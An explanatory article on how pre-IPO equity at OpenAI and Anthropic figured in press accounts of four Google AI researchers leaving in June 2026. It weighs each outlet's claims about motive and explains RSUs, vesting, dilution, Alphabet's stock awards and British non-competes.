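# Pre-IPO equity at OpenAI and Anthropic and the departures of Google AI researchers in 2026

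## Who left Google in June 2026, and what is pre-IPO equity?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are American artificial intelligence (AI) companies and two of Google's main AI rivals. In June 2026 both were still private and preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Between 17 and 24 June, two of Google's most prominent AI researchers announced that they were leaving for these companies, and Bloomberg reported that two more planned to do the same.

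People who join a company before it lists usually take part of their pay as pre-IPO equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. This equity gains value if the share price rises, and several news outlets cited that prospect as a reason for the moves. None of the four researchers' pay terms are public.

### The four researchers

Noam Shazeer, a vice president of engineering at Google, co-led the development of Gemini, the company's flagship family of AI models. He first joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most of today's large language models. He announced on X on Wednesday 17 June that he would join OpenAI, as Dey and Cai reported in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s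 efforts*, gives the day as Thursday, and Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) shows the post with a timestamp of 18 June. The difference is probably due to time zones. He was to lead research on model architecture at OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026), which cites the data firm Dealroom.

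On 19 June, John Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. He is best known as co-creator of AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, as Singh noted in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, alongside Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He had since worked on models of how proteins bind to one another and to the small molecules used in drugs, and Kahn describes him as intrigued by the use of large language models as scientific tools.

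Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026) cites a source who said Jumper had a year of garden leave, during which a departing employee stays on the old employer's payroll and can't yet start work for the new one. A full year would run well past the listing that Anthropic was then planning for the autumn. Whether his equity counts as pre-IPO equity therefore depends on whether Anthropic granted it when he signed or will grant it when he starts, and neither side has made that public.

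The evidence that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were leaving was at first weaker than for the two researchers who had announced their moves. On 24 June Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that both men planned to leave Google for Anthropic. Neither had announced a move, and Google and Anthropic did not comment, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Julia Love, the reporter who broke the story, said in a Bloomberg television interview that colleagues regarded both as key contributors to Gemini. Adler worked on AI coding, and Pritzel worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. By late August Fortune (2026) was describing all four researchers as departures, and it described Adler and Pritzel as fellow AlphaFold researchers who had followed Jumper.

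David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, had also left Google earlier in the year to found a London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, which Fortune reports was worth $5.1 billion after its first funding round. Shazeer and Jumper were going to established competitors, which is why Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called their moves genuine lab-to-lab defections. A founder takes a large stake in an unproven company, whereas someone joining OpenAI or Anthropic in June 2026 was taking a small stake in a company that investors already valued at close to a trillion dollars.

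Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 7% on Monday 22 June, the first trading day after both announcements, and closed about 5% down, Business Insider reported. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* put the loss in market value at about $264 billion and called it the steepest one-day fall since May 2025. The Next Web reported a fall of roughly 6%, or $245 billion, and attributed all of it to Jumper's departure.

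That attribution is too simple. Shazeer's announcement was only days old, and IBTimes UK lists other pressures on the stock, including unease about the cost of AI, for which Alphabet had raised some $141 billion in debt and equity since October. Another was an interview published the day before, in which Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued that AI models were becoming a commodity. Even if the departures caused the whole fall, it would measure only how much investors thought Google had lost. It is not evidence of why Shazeer or Jumper left, and neither had given a public reason, as Kahn pointed out the next day. The fall also came two days before Bloomberg's report on Adler and Pritzel.

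### Shazeer's earlier return to Google

Shazeer had left Google once before, and Google had paid heavily to get him back. During his first stint he built a chatbot called Meena, which Google declined to release. He quit in 2021 and founded Character.AI with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas. Its chatbots imitated celebrities and fictional characters, and it drew more than 20 million monthly users at its peak, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*.

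In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology and hired its two founders and some of their research team, but did not buy the company. Character.AI continued under an interim chief executive. Reuters reported at the time that the deal also gave the startup more funding, but the startup did not disclose the amount. The figure of about $2.7 billion comes from people with knowledge of the deal, cited in a newspaper report that Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* excerpts.

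Futurism noted that Shazeer was neither the sole nor the direct recipient of the $2.7 billion. His part came through his stake in Character.AI, and sources told the Wall Street Journal that it ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. IBTimes UK gives a higher estimate, saying that he owned 30% to 40% of the company and netted between $750 million and $1 billion, though Outlook Business' *Noam Shazeer leaves Google to join OpenAI* cautions that no official figure is public. Both ends of that range equal the assumed stake multiplied by a company value of $2.5 billion. The estimate therefore looks like a calculation from the deal's reported size and adds little independent evidence of what he received, so "hundreds of millions" is the safer figure.

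By either figure, Shazeer was already very rich when he chose OpenAI, less than two years after his return. Kahn presumes that any period Shazeer had to serve to collect the money had ended by then. If so, the Character.AI deal no longer gave him a financial reason to stay.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in June 2026

On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. A post-money valuation is the value a funding round puts on a company, including the new money, so the investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. Anthropic also reported that its revenue had reached a yearly rate of more than $47 billion that month.

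Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An S-1 is the registration document a company files before an IPO, and it describes the company's accounts, risks and share terms. Filing confidentially allows the SEC to review a draft before the public can read it. Anthropic wrote in its notice that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. Bloomberg expected a debut as soon as the autumn (*Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). In March, it had reported that Anthropic was considering an IPO as soon as October (*Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October*, 2026).

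OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) reports that the company's most recent funding round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and that it was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing as soon as the autumn. An earlier Reuters account, published by Free Malaysia Today as *Anthropic confidentially files for US IPO* (2026), said OpenAI was aiming for September, with a possible value of up to $1 trillion.

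OpenAI itself was much more guarded. It published *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a notice of a few sentences, because it expected the filing to leak. The company gave no date and warned that a listing "may be a while", since some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was still private. Shazeer announced his move nine days later. He could reasonably have hoped for an IPO within months, but OpenAI had not promised one.

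### How pre-IPO equity works

Companies mostly grant equity in two forms. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the holder one share, free of charge, once they meet set conditions, usually staying in the job for a certain time. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant, so it is worth using only when the share's value has risen above that price.

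Suppose a private company grants a newly hired researcher 1,000 units when one share is worth $100. Once all the units belong to the researcher, their value before tax depends on the share price as follows.

| Share price at sale | Value of 1,000 RSUs | Gain on 1,000 options with a fixed price of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (the price halves) | $50,000 | $0 |
| $100 (no change) | $100,000 | $0 |
| $200 (the price doubles) | $200,000 | $100,000 |

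Investors and recruiters use "upside" to mean the possible rise in share price after the grant. A researcher's RSUs still have some value if the price halves. Options pay only the amount the price has risen since the grant, so they suit a young company with a low share price better than one whose price has already climbed a long way.

Vesting is the schedule by which granted equity becomes the employee's own. If the researcher's 1,000 units vested in equal yearly steps over four years, 250 would vest each year. Someone who left after two years would keep 500 and lose the other 500, so at a price of $200 their forgone equity would be $100,000. A person who leaves Google with unvested Alphabet shares loses them in the same way, and the new employer's grant has to make up for that loss before the move brings any gain. After the 2024 deal, Character.AI's staff received cash for their vested shares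 and were to receive more at the same price as their remaining shares vested, according to a report that techyes reproduces.

Vesting also limits what a recent recruit gains on the day of an IPO. On the yearly schedule in the example, a researcher who started in June 2026 would own none of the 1,000 shares when the company listed that autumn. The first 250 would vest in June 2027 and the last 250 in June 2030, so the researcher's gain would depend much more on the share price over those years than on the opening-day price.

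When a company issues new shares to raise money, its share price rises by a smaller percentage than its valuation. The price of one share is roughly the company's valuation divided by its fully diluted share count, which includes all existing shares plus those that options, RSUs and convertible securities would create. For example, a company worth $100 billion with one billion fully diluted shares has a share price of about $100. If it then issues 100 million new shares in a round that values it at $200 billion, including the money raised, its valuation doubles but each share is worth about $182. AI companies raise large amounts of money often, so this dilution can be considerable.

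Shares in a private company are also harder to sell. An employee of a listed company such as Alphabet can normally sell shares on the exchange soon after they vest. An employee of a private company has no exchange to sell on, and many private companies add a condition that RSU holders receive shares only after an IPO or a sale of the company. Some private companies arrange a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some shares to investors or to the company itself. In June 2026, OpenAI was working toward a tender offer, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). In the example, a tender offer at $150 a share after the first year might let the researcher sell 100 of the 250 vested shares for $15,000. The value of the other 150 would still depend on the later price.

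After an IPO, staff and earlier investors usually face a lock-up, a period of often about six months during which they may not sell some or all of their shares. If the example company lists at $200 a share when the researcher has 500 vested shares, they are worth $100,000 that day. If the price has fallen to $50 when the lock-up ends, the researcher can sell them for $25,000, half their value at the time of the grant.

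## What did Bloomberg, Business Insider and others say about the motive?

The news outlets that linked the departures to the coming IPOs made claims of different strengths. Some wrote only that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer staff a possible gain from equity that Google could not. Others wrote that equity was one of several things that influenced the researchers. Business Insider went furthest and came close to claiming that the researchers would have stayed at Google without the equity.

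Public filings and valuations are enough to show that OpenAI and Anthropic had pre-IPO equity to offer. Showing that the equity influenced a particular researcher requires a statement from that person or from someone who knows their thinking. Showing that it was the deciding reason for the move also requires reason to believe that the researcher would have turned down the same job without the prospect of a gain.

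More than one thing can decide a move in this sense. A Google researcher might be short of computing power and also have an offer of valuable equity from a rival. If the researcher would have stayed either with more computing power or without the equity offer, both were decisive, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real reason.

### Bloomberg's report

Much of the coverage goes back to Bloomberg's report of 24 June on Adler and Pritzel. Later accounts of the report make only modest claims about motive. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals*, a short item that names Bloomberg as its source, calls the two IPOs and their associated equity packages "one likely reason" for the departures. It is unclear whether that judgement is Bloomberg's or The Decoder's.

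In a Bloomberg television interview about her story, Julia Love said that shortly before Shazeer announced his departure, Google had moved computing power from one of his projects to a larger team in London. She added that Bloomberg was still working out what had happened.

Business Insider cited Bloomberg for the news about Adler and Pritzel, but it was Business Insider that ranked equity above dissatisfaction with Google as a motive. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Bloomberg did the same.

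### Business Insider's argument

Business Insider published its analysis by 25 June. The Chinese news site ifeng retold it the next morning in 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), or "Why is Google suddenly losing so many AI researchers?" The argument is roughly as follows, set out as premises and a conclusion.

1. Google pays its staff largely in RSUs, and its parent company is already worth more than $4 trillion.
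2. Stock in a company of that size can still bring a good return, but the return is more predictable and has less room to multiply.
3. Researchers who join OpenAI or Anthropic now can often get a substantial amount of pre-IPO equity. If the company lists successfully in 2026 or 2027, that equity could be worth far more by the end of the lock-up.
4. In Silicon Valley, talented people go where the possible return on equity is largest.
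5. The departures therefore have more to do with the search for equity gains than with discontent at Google.

Business Insider said there might be some truth in reading the departures as a verdict on Google's AI strategy, since Google has many businesses to look after while OpenAI and Anthropic put almost all their effort into frontier research, and top researchers like that focus. But it said money was perhaps the simpler explanation. 凤凰网科技 was blunter, and the second half of its headline translates as "US media: it's still about money".

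The first three premises are mostly sound, but they show only that equity was available. The difference in room to grow was also smaller than the usual one between a listed giant and a startup. Alphabet would have to add more than $4 trillion to double in value, while Anthropic would have to add $965 billion to its May valuation. A doubling is easier to imagine at Anthropic, but a tenfold rise is harder to imagine because, even without dilution, it would make the company worth $9.65 trillion, more than twice as much as Alphabet.

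This also weakens Business Insider's historical argument that moving from a mature listed company to a fast-growing startup is one of the most reliable ways to build exceptional wealth, especially when an IPO is expected. The largest fortunes of this kind usually go to people who join while a company is small, and the success stories leave out everyone who joined a startup that failed. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were much safer bets than a new startup, but their high valuations left less room for further gains.

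Inferring the researchers' motives from the available equity depends on the fourth premise, which is the weakest. It is false as a strict rule, because Google would then have lost nearly every researcher with an offer from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Love stressed that only a small number of people had left. It is more plausible as an industry-wide tendency, but that isn't enough to establish why these four researchers left, especially since at least one was already very rich.

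Business Insider cited Shazeer, who had already made a large sum by leaving Google for Character.AI and was now moving to OpenAI, which had just filed for an IPO. It reasoned that he would probably get another large payout, assuming he received new equity at OpenAI.

The example shows that leaving Google once made Shazeer rich, but not that he left to get rich. Google's refusal to release his chatbot is another possible motive. His gain also came from a founder's stake and a licensing deal, not an IPO, and the money came from Google, the kind of large listed company that is supposed to offer less. His OpenAI equity, the part of the example relevant to June 2026, is an assumption. It is reasonable because companies preparing to list usually pay senior staff partly in equity, but the size and terms of his equity matter a great deal and are not public. The example also has no bearing on Jumper,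 Adler or Pritzel, none of whom had founded a company and sold its technology back to Google.

A researcher may also leave for reasons other than equity or discontent. Someone could be content at Google, expect no great financial gain and still prefer a company that works on little besides frontier AI. Business Insider mentioned this attraction but treated it as part of the case for discontent. If it is a separate motive, showing that the four were not unhappy at Google would not show that they left for the equity.

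### Outlets that gave equity a smaller part

Kahn came closest to Business Insider's view, and published first. In Fortune (2026) on 23 June, he suggested that the simplest explanation "might simply be money". He acknowledged that Shazeer and Jumper were already extremely well paid and that both probably held special Google stock awards that vest faster than usual, but said that an IPO can create generational wealth.

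Kahn and Business Insider both relied on the simplicity of the IPO explanation, which is a poor reason to accept it here. The prospect of an IPO gain would fit almost any move to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 equally well, including one by a researcher who barely thought about the money, so its fit with these four moves is weak evidence that it caused them.

Also on 23 June, before Bloomberg's report, Axios wrote that top researchers make a complicated calculation based on four factors: the financial reward, their access to computing power, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly and in line with the researcher's own beliefs. Axios said the coming IPOs could have more upside than the listed companies can offer. It called the other three factors more subjective and did not rank the four.

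Axios' distinction may help explain why equity featured so heavily in the coverage. Journalists can easily look up a company's valuation and IPO plans, but a researcher's opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman or Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is usually private. So the financial motive is the easiest for outsiders to write about, whether or not it is the strongest.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both close to listing, so the prospect of an IPO does little to explain why Shazeer chose one and Jumper the other. Their views of each company's research and leadership, which the list also covers, might explain those choices.

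The Next Web wrote on 25 June that money was "part of it" and computing power was "the other half". It reported that Google's researchers had to queue for the company's own AI chips because outside customers, including Anthropic, were taking up capacity. It also argued that a pre-IPO equity package can be worth more than a comfortable salary at a giant whose share price already reflects its success. That comparison favours the startups too much. Google's researchers also receive stock, so the fair comparison is between the startups' equity and Google's.

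The Next Web also wrongly described Alphabet as worth $2 trillion. The article's own figures for the fall in Alphabet's shares imply about $4 trillion, in line with Business Insider's figure. The mistake matters a little, because a company worth $2 trillion would have more room to grow than one worth $4 trillion.

TechCrunch made the most limited claim, judging by *Дослідники штучного інтелекту продовжують залишати Google* (Сизов, 2026), which appears to be a Ukrainian translation of its article. The article mentions equity only at the end, where it says the departures may continue because both companies were preparing to list and this was a good time for them to attract leading researchers by promising shares. It does not say how much such promises mattered to the four people who had already left.

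### The evidence behind the claims

The table shows what each outlet wrote about equity when it covered the June departures and what evidence it had for any view of motive. The Bloomberg and TechCrunch entries rely on the later accounts described above.

| Outlet and date | Claim about equity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 23 June | One of four factors | General reasoning, with no source on motive |
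| Fortune, 23 June | Possibly the simplest explanation | Shazeer's earlier gain and the two men's likely pay at Google |
| Bloomberg, 24 June | One likely reason, in The Decoder's summary | Unnamed sources for the planned moves |
| Business Insider, by 25 June | A bigger factor than discontent, with a "perhaps" | Alphabet's market value, Shazeer's career and a general claim about Silicon Valley |
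| The Next Web, 25 June | Part of the reason, alongside computing power | Bloomberg's report and general reasoning |
| TechCrunch, by 26 June | A reason for more departures to follow | The two companies' IPO plans |

No outlet gave a figure for what OpenAI or Anthropic had offered any of the four. The pay figures in the coverage concern Shazeer's past. Bloomberg's anonymous sources are the only ones known to have had inside knowledge of any of the moves, and they are known to have confirmed only that Adler and Pritzel were leaving, not why.

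Hassabis responded to the departures at an event in Cannes by saying that Google had the deepest research bench of any AI lab, according to The Decoder. That may be true, but it concerns how many good researchers Google still has, and neither supports nor contradicts the argument that researchers left for equity.

In January, Fortune (2026) made an earlier version of this argument about Thinking Machines, a young AI startup that was losing staff to OpenAI, and had better evidence of motive. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher in contact with people there said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". This account was second-hand, but it did address why people had left.

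The reasoning in January was also different, because it was about risk and speed. A young startup's stock options might never pay out. Google and Meta had given AI researchers large awards that they could sometimes turn into cash within months, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could hope for a large payday within a year or two. This is a good reason to leave a young startup for any of the four bigger companies, but a much weaker reason to leave Google for Anthropic, since Google's stock was already the quickest to sell. A Google researcher's financial reason to move would have to be the size of the possible gain.

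The January article also makes the timing of the June moves weaker evidence of a financial motive. The departures became public within weeks of the two companies' IPO filings, but both companies had been talking about an IPO since at least January, and nobody has published when the four began negotiating. The dates fit a dispute over computing power as well as they fit a financial motive, since Google had moved resources away from Shazeer's project in the same period.

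Stronger evidence that equity influenced people at Google came only in August, when Fortune reported that five current and former staff had named pre-IPO stock as one of several causes of the departures. Earlier that month, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers wanted equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before an IPO, but that pay alone did not explain the movement between labs. An unnamed source also told Axios that Amodei worried about hires who came for the money. This suggests that equity did attract some people, although the remark does not identify any of the four researchers as such hires.

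## What could Google offer its researchers to stay?

Google already pays its researchers partly in shares, which they could easily sell and which by June 2026 were worth much more than when they were granted. OpenAI and Anthropic had to beat that package to win researchers on money. Google could enlarge the package for anyone it badly wanted to keep, but it could not easily offer a Gemini researcher a stake in a separate company with its own share price.

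### How Alphabet pays in stock

Alphabet grants most of its stock pay as RSUs. Large listed companies usually set a grant as a sum of money and divide it by a recent share price to get the number of units. At $350 a share, for example, a grant of $700,000 becomes 2,000 units. That number stays fixed even if the share price changes.

The units generally vest over four years, but Alphabet can vary the terms. Under the stock plan described in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), a committee of the board decides who receives awards, sets the size and conditions of each one, and may treat employees differently. Google can therefore give a handful of AI researchers larger or faster-vesting awards without doing the same for the rest of Alphabet's workforce, which totaled about 190,820 people at the end of 2025.

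Employees also receive new awards each year, which keep the cost of leaving high. Suppose a researcher gets 400 units every year and each grant vests in equal yearly steps over four years. Just after the fourth grant, the researcher has 100 unvested units from the oldest grant, 200 from the next, 300 from the one after that and all 400 from the newest. Leaving then would mean giving up 1,000 units, worth $350,000 at $350 a share. A year later, the researcher would still have 1,000 unvested units, because 400 vest and a new grant of 400 replaces them.

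An employee owes income tax on the market value of the shares when they vest, and Alphabet can hold back some of the shares to cover it. The employee can sell the rest on the exchange immediately unless the company's trading rules forbid it, as such rules commonly do shortly before financial results are released.

Alphabet (2026) gave these figures for company-wide unvested stock in its second-quarter report. They include a smaller group of awards that also depend on performance.

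| January to June 2026 | Units (millions) | Average value per unit when granted |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested at the start | 282 | $159.75 |
| Newly granted | 114 | $292.21 |
| Vested | 86 | $165.35 |
| Forfeited or cancelled | 16 | $180.00 |
| Unvested at the end | 294 | $208.46 |

Stock pay cost Alphabet $15.2 billion in those six months, up from $11.5 billion a year earlier. Alphabet mostly values units at their price on the day of the grant, so these figures leave out what staff gained as the shares rose. The 86 million units that vested were worth about $14 billion when Alphabet granted them and almost $26 billion at the share price in early April.

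The same rise made leaving more expensive. At the price on 4 June, the 294 million units still unvested at the end of the month were worth about $103 billion, up from $61 billion when granted. The $103 billion averages roughly $540,000 per employee, though senior AI staff probably hold far more and many other employees far less.

A rival can remove this obstacle by granting enough equity to replace what the researcher gives up. This would be very expensive for thousands of engineers, but a company worth nearly a trillion dollars could easily afford it for four people. Unvested stock therefore probably gave the best-known researchers less reason to stay than it gave ordinary staff.

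### How much Alphabet's shares grew

Alphabet's recent share price does not fit well with Business Insider's claim, as retold by 凤凰网科技, that gains on Google's stock are predictable and limited. Alphabet has two listed classes of stock, voting Class A and non-voting Class C, which trade at similar prices. Staff awards are in Class C. The approximate market values below are the share price multiplied by the 12.1 billion to 12.2 billion shares outstanding at the time.

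| Date | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $190 (Class A) | $2.3 trillion |
| 6 April 2026 | $297.66 (Class C) | $3.6 trillion |
| 4 June 2026 | $355.20 (Class A, in a sale of new shares) | $4.3 trillion |
| 14 September 2026 | $349.39 (Class A) | $4.2 trillion |

Alphabet's share price rose by about 87% from the start of 2025 to 4 June 2026, two weeks before Shazeer announced his move. That was a substantial gain for a company that was already among the largest in the world.

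Past growth isn't in itself a reason to stay, because researchers keep their vested shares when they leave and can hold them while working for a rival. The decision depends on how much their unvested units and any future grants might gain, and Business Insider's point is stronger here. To repeat the 87% rise from its June level, Alphabet would have to reach a value of about $8 trillion.

Alphabet's shares also gained little in the months after the departures. The 14 September price given in *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 3.2%* (Bannon, 2026) was slightly below the 4 June price. On 30 November the shares jumped about 7% as investors came to think Google was catching up in AI, according to the German article *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026).

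Alphabet's share price has been far from steady. Class C shares rose by 18% between 6 April and 4 June, and the stock then fell by about 5% in a single day after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. But Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.8 billion in the second quarter, most of it from businesses that existed long before Gemini. Its stock is therefore safer in the sense that it is much less likely to lose nearly all its value than shares in a company that depends on selling AI models. The stock's record since 2025 also doesn't support the view that its growth was bound to be small.

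### Special awards for AI researchers

Google was giving its leading AI researchers extra stock well before the June departures. The Information (2024) reported in *Google’s Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab*, citing people with direct knowledge of the grants, that selected DeepMind researchers had received restricted stock worth up to millions of dollars each. The grants came from a special pool, which one source said DeepMind's leaders were increasingly using to compete with OpenAI's offers. Google was making major staff cuts at the time.

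Kahn thought Shazeer and Jumper probably held faster-vesting awards, a later version of the same approach. He wrote that Google had adopted these awards to stop Meta's Superintelligence lab from luring researchers away with enormous pay packages.

Kahn calls the awards stock options, whereas The Information described restricted stock. The difference matters because options pay nothing unless the share price rises. Without the terms, it's unclear whether Google had changed the type of award or Kahn was using "options" loosely.

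Faster vesting makes an award more attractive because the money arrives sooner, but it gives the researcher less to lose by leaving. If an award of 10,000 units vests evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after one year gives up 7,500 units. If it vests evenly over two years, the same researcher gives up only 5,000. Google would have to keep adding new awards to give researchers the same incentive to stay.

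Quick vesting helps Google compete with cash-heavy offers more than with pre-IPO stock. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the DeepMind staff who named pre-IPO stock as one cause of the departures also pointed to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft. Alphabet shares that vest soon are almost as good as cash, so they closely match such offers. They do little for someone who is willing to wait several years for a much larger gain.

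Alphabet had enough shares to make very large awards to researchers. At the end of 2025 it had 534 million available under its stock plan, worth about $159 billion at the April share price. A hypothetical $1 billion award to one researcher would have used less than 1% of these shares. Alphabet nonetheless judged the 534 million too few for its expected needs and asked shareholders to approve another 200 million.

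Large awards may also lead colleagues who learn of them to ask for the same, and every new share slightly dilutes existing shareholders. Stock awards can use up cash too, because when Alphabet withholds shares to cover an employee's tax, it has to pay the tax authorities in cash. In June 2026, Alphabet arranged to sell up to $40 billion of new stock over time, mainly to meet tax obligations on employee stock awards, though it had sold none by the end of the month.

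It is not publicly known whether Google made counter-offers to any of the four researchers, or how much it offered. A spokesperson told Business Insider that Google was confident it could attract and retain people, including from rival labs, and that a handful of departures would not change its overall trajectory. Hassabis made a similar point on stage in Cannes, saying "We win our fair share of the top talent," as quoted by Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*. Both had an interest in reassuring staff and investors, and neither mentioned a new pay measure.

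### What a listed company cannot copy

Google could match the estimated value of almost any offer by adding cash or Alphabet shares. It could also imitate some of a startup's risk and reward, because its stock plan permits options that last for up to ten years. At a share price of $350, a $1 million award would be 2,857 RSUs, or 8,571 options if each option is worth a third of the share price.

| Later share price | Value of 2,857 RSUs | Gain on 8,571 options |
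|---|---|---|
| $350 (no change) | $1 million | $0 |
| $700 (the price doubles) | $2 million | $3 million |

Options would have given the researcher much more upside from Alphabet's stock, but they could have expired worthless. Under the plan, Alphabet also cannot set the option price below the market price on the day of the grant, so Google could not use options to let someone buy in at last year's price.

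A larger award would still be stock in Alphabet as a whole. Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube and Android, brought in 79% of Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A researcher could make Gemini much better and see only a small effect on the share price, which also depends on advertising, court cases and much else. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the models are most of the business. Someone who expects to improve either company's models a great deal, or who thinks that company will do better than Google, has a reason to want its stock in particular.

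Alphabet could get around this by granting equity in a subsidiary, as it has done outside Gemini. Its executive awards in 2026 included performance units worth about $130 million in Waymo, its self-driving car company, and $45 million in Wing, its drone delivery company. Alphabet also recorded a $2.1 billion compensation charge for Waymo in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests pay linked to a subsidiary's value can become very large.

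Alphabet's stock pay cost $15.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company expected to settle awards accounting for $14.1 billion of that in its own shares. The remaining $1.1 billion, up from $0.4 billion a year earlier, may include equity in its subsidiaries.

Gemini would be much harder to turn into a company with its own stock. Waymo sells rides and has raised money from outside investors, which gives Alphabet a basis for pricing its shares. Google's models serve its search engine, cloud business and other products, and Alphabet reports much of the cost of developing them centrally instead of charging it to one division. To value a "Gemini share", Alphabet would have to decide how much of the revenue from search or cloud came from the model. The value of researchers' shares would then depend on an internal formula that managers could change, whereas outside investors set the price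 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares.

Isomorphic Labs was a more natural option for Jumper, Adler and Pritzel, who had all worked on AlphaFold. Alphabet spun the drug-discovery company out of DeepMind in 2021, and Hassabis leads both. Some of the original AlphaFold authors had moved there by July 2026. It is not publicly known whether Google offered any of the three a stake in Isomorphic, and a stake might not have been enough. Kahn notes that the company focuses its research on commercial uses, and he believed Jumper would leave only for a better scientific opportunity.

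Four senior researchers left Google on 5 August to start a company, Discovery Loop, with Google's backing. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had worked there for 27 years, founded it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They want AI to propose experiments, run them, look at the results and design the next round. Google invested in the company, became its cloud partner and was reportedly supplying its first year of computing power, according to the Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) in *谷歌四位大神离职创业，老东家出钱又出算力* ("Four Google greats leave to start a company, with money and computing power from their old employer").

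快刀青衣 argues that Google was keeping important research within its reach without keeping the researchers on its staff. The arrangement lets founders own part of a new company from the start, and Google shares in any success, but the researchers still leave Google. It would also have been a poor alternative for someone who wanted to work on an existing frontier model with a large team, as Shazeer was going to do at OpenAI.

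### Non-competes and garden leave in Britain

In Britain, Google DeepMind could also delay researchers' moves to competitors. Non-compete agreements barred some of its staff there from working for a competitor for up to 12 months after leaving, according to four former employees quoted in a Business Insider report excerpted on Slashdot. DeepMind put some of them on extended garden leave. Fortune (2025) puts the restrictions at six to 12 months, and TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* adds that the full year applied to some senior researchers.

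A researcher loses little salary during a paid year off, but the harm to their career is greater, since new models come out every few months and a rival may not want to hold a job open. TechRepublic quotes one former DeepMind employee as asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, made the complaints public in 2025.

In 2026 a delay in starting work could also reduce the value of an equity offer. Suppose a private company promises a researcher $1 million in stock when its shares are worth $100 each. If the company fixes the number of stock units when the researcher signs, the grant is 10,000 units. If it waits until the researcher starts a year later, and the share price has doubled to $200, the grant is only 5,000. A researcher on garden leave for a year from June 2026 could miss all the growth in the share price before and just after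 an IPO.

This makes garden leave Google's only tool that could directly reduce the appeal of pre-IPO equity. But a rival can avoid this effect by fixing the grant early, and a well-known researcher such as Jumper has the bargaining power to ask for that. The restriction also covers only part of Google's AI staff. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's business, and California, where Google has its headquarters, generally treats such clauses as void.

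Widespread use of rules that slow departures could also hurt Google's recruiting, because a researcher choosing between job offers may prefer an employer that is easier to leave. The accounts of former employees show that some staff resented the restrictions, but not how many people stayed because of them.

### Alphabet's stake in Anthropic

Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, the company that Jumper, Adler and Pritzel chose. Business Insider noted that this stake partly protects Google if Anthropic pulls ahead. In March 2025, the New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights, though later investments and funding rounds may have changed that share. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, each percentage point was worth $9.65 billion.

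Alphabet's "other income", which includes gains on the securities it owns, rose from $2.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $98.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Anthropic completed a funding round in May 2026, and the higher value of Alphabet's stake in the company may explain part of this gain. But Alphabet also has a large holding in the rocket company SpaceX, whose shares were trading publicly by June, so the whole gain can't be attributed to Anthropic.

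When researchers leave for Anthropic, Alphabet's investment in the company softens the loss for shareholders, because Alphabet gains if those researchers make Anthropic more valuable. The investment does much less to persuade researchers to stay. Even a 14% stake would have been worth about $135 billion in June, or 3% of Alphabet's market value. If Anthropic doubled in value and nothing else changed, Alphabet's shares would rise by only about 3%, while a researcher's Anthropic stock would roughly double, before any dilution.

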